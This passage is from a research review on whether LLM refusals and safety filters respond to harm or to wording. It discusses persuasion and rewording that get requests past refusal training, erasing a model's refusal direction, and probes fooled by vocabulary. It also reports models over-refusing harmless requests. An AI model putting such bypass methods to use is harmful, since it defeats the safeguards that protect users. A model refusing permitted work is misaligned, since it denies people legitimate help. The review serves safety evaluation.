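|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The persuasion technique worked on four of Anthropic's models but had the opposite effect on a fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, and on two models from other developers, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two remaining models showed no clear change.

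An earlier exchange can also make a chatbot less willing to comply. When Jordan first asked a harmless factual question about the same topic, all nine models became less likely to give the opinion. But in the study by Meincke and colleagues, the commitment principle had the largest effect after the model had answered a related request. The opening questions and the requests that followed differed between the two studies, so the results do not contradict each other.

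Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public safety tests that six of the models sometimes refused. No model became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. The test provides no direct evidence about the most clearly harmful requests because it left them out. None of the rewording and persuasion studies covers models released after August 2026.

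In a final check, Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then always answered 263 of them. The rewriting changed what the user asked for as well as the wording. An explanation of how a type of fraud works may be harmless even when instructions for committing it are not, so a fall in refusals is evidence of a failed filter only if the answers still serve the harmful aim.

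## Whether refusal inside the model follows harm or wording

Refusal rates show how often a chatbot answers a reworded request, but not why. The model may fail to detect that the request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Developers would have to teach the model what counts as harm in the first case, and tie refusal more closely to the harm it already detects in the second.

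To find out whether refusal follows harm or wording, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. They have found signals of harm that differ from the signals that produce a refusal, and that classifiers trained to detect harm often respond to wording instead.

### How a probe reads a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that the next layer updates. The model combines each token with the ones before it, so the hidden state of the last token can carry information about the whole request.

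Researchers build a probe in four steps:

1. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record one hidden state, x, for each request. This is usually the state of the last token in a chosen layer.
2. They fit a linear classifier, which gives each number in the list a weight: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, or w · x + b for short. Logistic regression, a common choice, turns the score into a probability of harm, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).
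3. They choose a threshold and flag every request that scores above it.
4. They test the probe on requests that they did not use for training.

A simpler method, the difference of means, needs no fitting:

r = (average x for harmful requests) − (average x for harmless requests)

The score is then r · x. If a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0) and only the first number would affect the score. A new request at (4, 9) would score 16, and one at (2, 9) would score 8.

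Probes are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a probe with a high AUC can still flag the wrong requests if its threshold is badly placed.

Both methods pick up any difference between the two sets of examples. If the harmful requests are all commands about crime and the harmless ones are all questions about cooking, a high AUC could reflect differences in harm, topic or grammar.

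### From one direction to two

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference of means to 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They read the hidden states at the chat template, the markers that software adds after a user's message to signal the model's turn. Erasing the resulting direction from a model's activations mostly stopped it from refusing harmful instructions, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

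The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so this direction could have represented either harm or refusal. Other researchers, however, often treated it as a measure of harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, so the harmful requests that a model answered lay close to those it refused. At the last token of the template, just before the reply begins, the states grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

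Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the template, which is that the model may have misjudged the harm of the requests it handled wrongly. To test this, they asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

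The refusal direction seems quite shallow. In Zhao and colleagues' illustration of the same test with a harmful request, adding this direction changes the model's answer from "Certainly", which is correct, to "No". The direction evidently makes the model produce words that typically begin a refusal, even when those words deny that a request is dangerous.

A model can therefore answer a polite or persuasive request while still representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested a detector built from the harm signal on persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2's refusal training. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But the harm signal stayed strong for only some kinds of prompt that got past refusal training, so wording can apparently weaken either the harm signal or the refusal signal.

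Later studies found the same separation between detecting harm and refusing under other conditions, such as a change of language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that refuses less reliably outside English. In its middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in English and the five Indian languages (a cosine of about 0.9), but almost at a right angle to the change that produced a refusal. Strengthening the harm signal throughout the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Before this intervention, the signal was also stronger in English, so weaker detection in the other languages may still explain part of the gap in refusals.

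*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models after further training on ordinary data, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. At the last token of the request, a probe from the original model still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly in every version (an AUC of at least 0.9987). At the last token of the template, the gap between the two groups shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the model's internal directions for harm and refusal, so that a strong harm signal is more likely to lead to a refusal.

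Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information a model's states contain, but not whether the model uses it. Their main tests also compare requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with everyday instructions. The two sets differ so much in vocabulary that a near-perfect AUC cannot show whether the probe detects harm or wording.

### Different harms, different signals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, reduced the problem of vocabulary by matching their examples. For each of 11 kinds of harm they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with similar topics and sentence forms, such as a request for a post mocking an ethnic group and one for a post celebrating it. They calculated a harm direction for each category, v, and a general one for all categories together, g (scaled to length 1). They then removed the general part from each category's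 direction:

category signal = v − (v · g)g

Park and colleagues added these category signals to harmless prompts in three models, then measured how often each model judged the prompts harmful and how often it refused. In Qwen2.5 7B, the signal for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1% of the prompts. The signal for illegal activity raised that share by just 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1% of the prompts.

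Within each model, categories that raised harm judgments more also tended to produce more refusals (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94), but hate in Qwen was an exception. This is relevant to civil hate because it suggests that a model can register hateful content and still have little tendency to refuse. Park and colleagues added the signals artificially, so it remains to be tested whether a civil but hateful request has this effect.

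### Probes that learn the collection

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case that probes respond to wording, in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on at most 500 prompts from one harmful collection and at most 500 from one harmless collection. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of other prompts from the same two collections.

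They then tested the probes on prompt collections not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught | Dolly (harmless), flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
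| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Larger models did not give better probes. Reading the first or middle layer, or using models without chat training, made little difference.

In one of several further tests of what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases. On familiar collections, these classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, mostly above 95%. A probe's high score on familiar data is therefore no evidence that it detects anything deeper than vocabulary. Nor does the comparison prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different clues.

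In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of each prompt with something harmless but kept its sentence pattern, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. It then reworded these harmless prompts to change their sentence patterns. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Test prompts | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
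|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harm removed, sentence kept | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harm removed, sentence reworded | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The prompts in the last two rows are all harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means the probe wrongly flagged about three quarters of them. Across the collections tested, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of harmless prompts that kept the original sentence. Rewording these prompts removed most of the false alarms. The content was harmless both before and after, which is good evidence that the probes reacted to phrasing.

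The substitutions may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4o was told to choose harmless words that looked or sounded like the dangerous ones, as in replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". A language model may read such a phrase as a misspelling of the crime. The test also measures only false alarms, not whether a probe would miss a harmful request after similar rewording, which matters most for civil language.

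The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain such words on purpose.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmful and two harmless collections, including ones on which the probes had failed. The models could evidently tell these harmful and harmless prompts apart, but the probes had not learned to detect the difference. The harmful prompts were the standard ones, full of trigger words, so this test does not show how well the models would judge civil versions.

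The experiments show that probes trained on one harmful and one harmless collection fail on new data, but the model's activations may still contain a usable signal of harm. A probe trained this way only has to learn which collection a prompt came from. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate them by sentence form and then classify AdvBench's harmful requests as harmless because they are also instructions.

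### What broader training changes

Probes trained on many collections do better on new ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains probes on all collections but one and tests them on the one left out. Ordinary testing overstated performance by 8 to 16 points across four models. This gap is much smaller than in the narrow experiments, although the two studies use different measures. Even so, a classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection from the raw activations 89% of the time, and the directions that identified the collection partly overlapped with those that identified unsafe prompts.

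*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combines signals from several layers in a detector that beat open guard models and generalized better to unseen benchmarks. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks the harm signal from layer to layer and reaches an average F1 score of 0.89 on eight benchmarks. These scores support using a model's internal states to detect harm, but a detector can also score well on a benchmark full of alarming words by detecting those words.

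*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 450 pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, which makes vocabulary a less useful clue. One request in each pair is harmful and the other is legitimate work. For instance, analysing a malicious program after an attack involves much the same technical terms as adapting it for a new attack. The table shows results for the main set of 70 pairs.

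| What the classifier read | Training data | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 200 general requests | 0.98–0.99 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Activations | 200 general requests | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Activations | 3,008 requests in 43 categories | – | 0.94–0.97 |

When trained on the same data, text-only classifiers did little better than guessing on the matched pairs, while probes kept a good part of their ability. The activations therefore contained useful information that the text-only classifiers had not learned. Probes trained on broader data did much better still, but they also combined the activations differently, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

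Probes that ranked requests well did not always filter them well. With thresholds set on general requests, the narrowly trained probes in the table caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. The broadly trained probes caught 87% to 97% and blocked 13% to 26%. On the other three sets of pairs, they blocked fewer harmless requests (5% to 14%) but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

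The matched pairs also contained verbal clues. Text-only classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the 70 pairs reached an AUC of about 0.95 on the rest, and adding activations did not measurably improve it. Matching the topic is evidently not enough to rule out wording as an explanation.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found that a probe's advantage over a text-only classifier depends on the test. Probes trained on XSTest beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on held-out types of XSTest prompt, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other collections. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in one of those other collections. Some of the very low catch rates that Wang and colleagues found may likewise reflect both a poor ranking and a badly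 placed threshold.

### Asking the model to classify first

Since models judge harm well when asked directly, a probe might do better if it reads the model just after such a question. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on 13 benchmarks covering attempts to get around safety training, instructions hidden in other text, and ordinary chat. They added a short text after the user's message, read the probe at the end of it, and then removed the text so it would not affect the chatbot's reply. Every test used data the probe had not trained on.

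The table shows the average change in AUC compared with adding nothing, in points of 0.01.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| An instruction to label the message A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| An instruction to label it malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

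The unrelated fact tests whether any extra text helps, and the instruction to read carefully tests whether attention without a decision is enough. On Llama, neither helped, but the instruction to classify improved ranking by almost 4 points. It worked about as well with the empty labels A and B as with meaningful ones, so the gain in ranking comes mainly from the format of a classification task. Naming the real categories did help when the probe was limited to flagging 1% of harmless messages.

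This result makes it harder to conclude that the probe reads harm. If the added text worked by drawing out the model's judgment of malice, a question about malice should have beaten a choice between two meaningless letters. David and Fomin "make no claim that the probe reads ground-truth harmfulness". The A-or-B version of their added text contains no attack vocabulary, so trigger words in the instruction cannot explain the gain. But the instruction is itself a phrasing pattern of the general kind that caused errors in the earlier probes.

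### Harmful requests without alarming words

The main evidence that refusal follows harm comes from a small behavioural experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open chat model. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) sorted public prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained trigger words, with 120 prompts in each group. Kwon pre-registered the test and fixed the word list and labels before looking at any results.

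| Prompts | Refused | Average harm score from a probe (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with trigger words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without trigger words | 8% | 0.04 |

The model refused harmful requests even without trigger words. Trigger words made it refuse far more harmless requests, but Kwon treats the measured effect as an upper limit. The harmless prompts with trigger words all came from XSTest, and those without came from Alpaca, so the two sets differ in more than vocabulary.

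Kwon describes the harmful comparison as stripping the trigger words, but both harmful groups are unedited AdvBench requests, some of which happen to contain no word on the list. This keeps the source and general style similar, but the model may have responded to AdvBench's characteristic phrasing in both groups. The probe's scores may also reflect that phrasing.

A refusal rate of 100% also makes it impossible to tell whether trigger words make refusal more likely. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of the harmless prompts with trigger words. If the groups again had 120 prompts each, the 7-point difference between the two harmful groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the effect of the words could be zero or moderately large.

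These results seem to contradict Golchin and Wetter's audit, in which most AdvBench requests got harmful answers once a model had rewritten them without trigger words. Kwon tested two small models and the audit tested ten, including GPT-4o, but the difference in prompts is probably more important. Kwon's requests lacked certain words but still stated a harmful aim in AdvBench's usual style. The audit's rewrites removed trigger words and also moved requests into fictional settings, which changed their apparent purpose.

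Both results can be right if refusal depends on how explicit a request's aim is. That would also fit Karne's experiment, in which Gemma 4 31B answered far more requests when the aim was only implied than when it was stated. Removing a few alarming words would then have little effect on refusals as long as the aim remained explicit, but hiding the aim would greatly reduce them. To test this, researchers would have to remove first the alarming words and then the explicit aim from the same requests, measuring both refusals and the harm signal at each stage.

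## Harmless text that sounds harmful

A filter that relies on alarming words will block harmless text that contains them, as well as miss harm expressed without them. Kwon's small chatbot made the first mistake. Some detectors of implied hate also flagged news reports about racist crimes, and some probes flagged harmless questions phrased like dangerous ones.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

On social media, false alarms can most affect people whose ordinary speech sounds harsh to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that the toxicity classifiers of the time flagged African American English more often than other English.

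Newer filters have a similar problem with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target black people, gay people and women. At least five annotators from the targeted group judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. By majority vote, they judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses and the rest to be derogatory.

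The nine systems were Perspective API, four moderation tools and four general-purpose language models. Their agreement with the annotators was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Given only basic instructions, none was more accurate than a rule that labels every post reclaimed. Nearly all did worse than chance on the slur against black people. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, so its flags were useless for distinguishing them.

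The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators knew to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic instructions did not mention this. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were also built for chatbot conversations and cannot label a slur as reclaimed, so Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" verdict as "derogatory". The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old by late-2026 standards.

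Fuller instructions, with definitions and the assumption about the author, helped some models, but Llama 3.1 changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Chance and Chang also changed the policy for ShieldGemma, a guard model, to state that reclaimed slurs are allowed. Its F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing the two uses. However, the larger fall for reclaimed posts could reflect a small improvement.

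### Requests that only sound dangerous

Researchers use collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to measure over-refusal in chatbots. The first was XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a safe prompt about how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

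In August 2026 Jordan gave six models the safe part of XSTest, the difficult part of OR-Bench (1,319 prompts) and a newer collection called FalseReject. The table shows how often the models refused these harmless prompts.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's input filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
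| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer separates these models. Its prompts have been public for years, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Over-refusal remains common on the harder collections. The measured rates may be slightly too low, because Jordan counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed on it.

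Anthropic runs a separate filter in front of Opus 5. The two rows for Opus 5 show that this filter caused almost three quarters of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not have removed the filter's refusals.

Two studies of other subjects found refusals by a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a task about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first, although the order of the options cannot make the question more dangerous. Opus 5 never refused in this study.

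*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text. Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the benchmark's items, and in 672 of 675 cases it cited a restriction on harmful cybersecurity content. These refusals count as over-refusals only if the items were harmless, which the refusal figures alone cannot show.

### What a stock refusal teaches

The refusals that developers use as training examples may be part of the problem. These usually begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the effect of each part. They trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests, and changed only how the refusals were written.

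The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered requests from two harmful collections (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two harmless ones (XSTest and OKTest).

| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
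| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

After training on stock sentences with reasons, the model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how, but still warned against blowing up a house.

Kim and Kim argue that a model trained to answer every harmful request with the same stock sentence learns to connect that sentence with words that often appear in such requests. Reasons vary with each request and give the model more information about what makes the request harmful.

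To test this explanation, they trained five versions of Llama on data in which the stock sentence appeared only in refusals of requests containing one particular word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". The "shoot" version answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, such as where to shoot a good photo, compared with 88% for a model trained on reasons alone. Each of the other versions also answered fewer questions containing its own word. The result for "money" is less clear, because the share of those questions answered fell by 18 points even when the stock sentence was tied to a different word. There were also only 50 test questions per word.

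The stock sentence can do damage even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, the model answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With 15 different refusal sentences in place of one, it answered 55%. Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the damage. Kim and Kim found the same trend with larger models and more safety examples, but they didn't test any model with more than 80 billion parameters.

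### Sensitivity and response bias

A model may answer more harmless requests because it has become better at recognising harm, or only because it has become less likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities. It measures both sensitivity, or how well a filter tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and response bias, or how readily the filter refuses requests.

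If H is the share of harmful requests that a filter refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means the filter better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a d′ of 0 means it refuses both equally often. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

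Suppose a filter refuses 69% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones. Since z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(7%) about −1.5, d′ is 2 and c is 0.5. The table compares this filter with two possible replacements.

| Filter | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| More cautious | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| More discriminating | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

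The more cautious filter stops many more harmful requests than the original, but it is no better at telling them from harmless ones. Both replacements would get the same score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

In Jordan's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of 191 harmful HarmBench requests and Gemini 3 Flash refused 82%. Haiku also refused far more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, 33% compared with 7%. These figures give a d′ of about 2.6 for Haiku and 2.4 for Gemini, a difference too small to be reliable with so few harmful requests. Their response bias differs widely, at −0.85 for Haiku and 0.28 for Gemini, so Haiku's higher refusal rate on harmful requests seems to reflect a greater readiness to refuse more than a better ability to recognize harm.

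The same calculation shows that training with reasons alone helped Llama more than Mistral 7B, another model Kim and Kim trained. With AdvBench as the harmful requests and XSTest as the harmless ones, dropping the stock sentence raised d′ from about 1.8 to 2.6 for Llama, but only from about 2.3 to 2.4 for Mistral. Mistral refused far fewer harmless requests (25% instead of 51%) but also answered more harmful ones (4% instead of 1%), so most of its apparent improvement was a change in bias.

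### Stricter instructions mostly change the bias

Companies that build on a chatbot can adjust its behaviour with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and three levels of detail. Ten of the models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

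All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering. The average c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.55 with the answering prompts and 0.30 with the refusal prompts. At the study's typical d′ of about 2.4, this drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

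The priority in the prompt also affected d′, but less consistently. Average d′ ranged from 2.25 to 2.46, and the direction of the differences varied between models. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but had no significant effect on d′. An operator who writes stricter or clearer rules should therefore expect more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of model affected d′ much more than any system prompt did.

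Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only plain refusals. If a model declined a harmful request and suggested a safe alternative, they recorded a failure to refuse, so the figures understate how well some models handled these requests. A human rater agreed with the judge's labels for only 69% of 105 answers. The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received just 28 to 30 requests each, too few for a useful ranking. But the main result also held for the ten models that received the full set.

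### Tests that reward refusing everything

Safety tests often contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything can look safe. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models harmful and harmless requests on matching topics, first in plain text and then in an unusual format. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the unusual format, it refused 99% of both.

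Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in the unusual format, but only 30% of the harmless ones. The researchers call the difference between these two rates (H − F) the "harm gap". It was 61 percentage points for Qwen and 0 for Llama, which refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. A test without harmless requests would rank Llama as the safer model. With a second format, Llama's gap was 18 points, so it failed completely to separate harmful from harmless requests only in the first format. The researchers take no position on whether a chatbot should refuse all text in such formats.

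Researchers miss over-refusals when they use a guard model to grade the answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a needless refusal contains nothing unsafe, so a guard model such as Llama Guard 3 correctly labels it "safe".

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used the same difference, H − F, under its older name, Youden's J. It has 47 sets, each with three protein-design requests that differ mainly in how dangerous the protein or its source organism is. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at separating the highest-risk requests from the lowest-risk ones (J = 0.79), but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. A request about a dangerous organism can still be legitimate research, so J here measures how closely refusals followed the assigned risk, not whether each refusal was right.

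Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench found this across 32 models, and *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found a similar pattern with newly generated prompts. Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99% of the harmful prompts in *SSP-Bench* but answered only 68% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but responded safely to just 56% of the harmful ones. GPT-5 did well on both, at 97% and 93%, so developers can improve one without giving up the other.

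### Lowering the threshold to catch civil harm

An operator whose filter misses civil harm can lower the threshold for blocking. Suppose the filter separates blunt harm from harmless posts well (a d′ of 3) but separates civil harm from harmless posts poorly (a d′ of 1), and the scores for each kind of post follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the effects of lowering the threshold and of using a better filter that raises d′ for civil harm to 2.5.

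| Change | Harmless posts blocked | Blunt harm caught | Civil harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 26% |
| Lower threshold | 44% | almost 100% | 80% |
| Better discrimination | 5% | 91% | 80% |

On a site with 900 harmless posts, 80 bluntly harmful ones and 20 civilly worded harmful ones, the lower threshold would catch about 18 more harmful posts and block about 350 more harmless ones. In a filter that relies on wording, the harmless posts closest to the threshold are those that sound harsh, so people who swear, use reclaimed slurs or write in a stigmatised dialect would lose their posts first.

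Karne also found, in tests of guard models, that looser thresholds helped less than training a guard on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. But that training also made the guard flag more harmless requests that contained alarming words. A single sensitivity score (d′) for all requests would hide this side effect, so developers need to measure d′ separately for civil and alarming wording.

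## Judging policy, answers and context instead of wording

Consistency training, neutral restatement of requests and better probes are all meant to make a filter less sensitive to wording, but the filter still judges the same text by the same standard. Developers can also give the filter a written rule to apply, have it check the chatbot's answer, or show it the conversation around a message and the account that sent it.

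### Reading a written rule

The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which did best on Karne's indirect requests, receives a text and a policy from the operator. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then labels the text. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without training a new model. OpenAI recommends it for subtle subjects, risks with few labelled examples, and cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

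OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies to each text and got credit only if every label was right. The 120b safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general-purpose model it is based on. Accuracy on individual labels is higher than these figures, because one wrong label fails the whole text. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that got 92.6% of individual labels right would succeed on only about 46% of texts.

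OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reads a policy, and that reading the policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some launches. To reduce this load, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts its policy-reading model will assess. If those classifiers judge text by its tone, harmful text in civil language will never reach the policy-reading model.

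In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply a written policy, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 27 were unsafe. With Bluesky's policy in its instructions, Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them and raised about 15 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.60. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, so its F1 score was 0.22.

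Majumdar and colleagues found that models given only short definitions of the labels flagged too many posts. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. But this improvement is weak evidence about civil hate, because the rules were written for Bluesky's automated labels, which cover sexual content, graphic images and self-harm. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Even with identical rules, Gemma 4 often labelled posts rude that Qwen3.5 labelled safe.

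Not every guard model can use a policy. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

### When the rule changes and the verdict does not

A model may receive a rule and still judge a text by its own general idea of harm. To test for this, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge the same texts by three separate criteria:

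- Appearance: whether the text contains prominent offensive wording.
- Intention: whether the author supports or encourages harm.
- Demonstration: whether the text itself contains methods or details that someone could copy.

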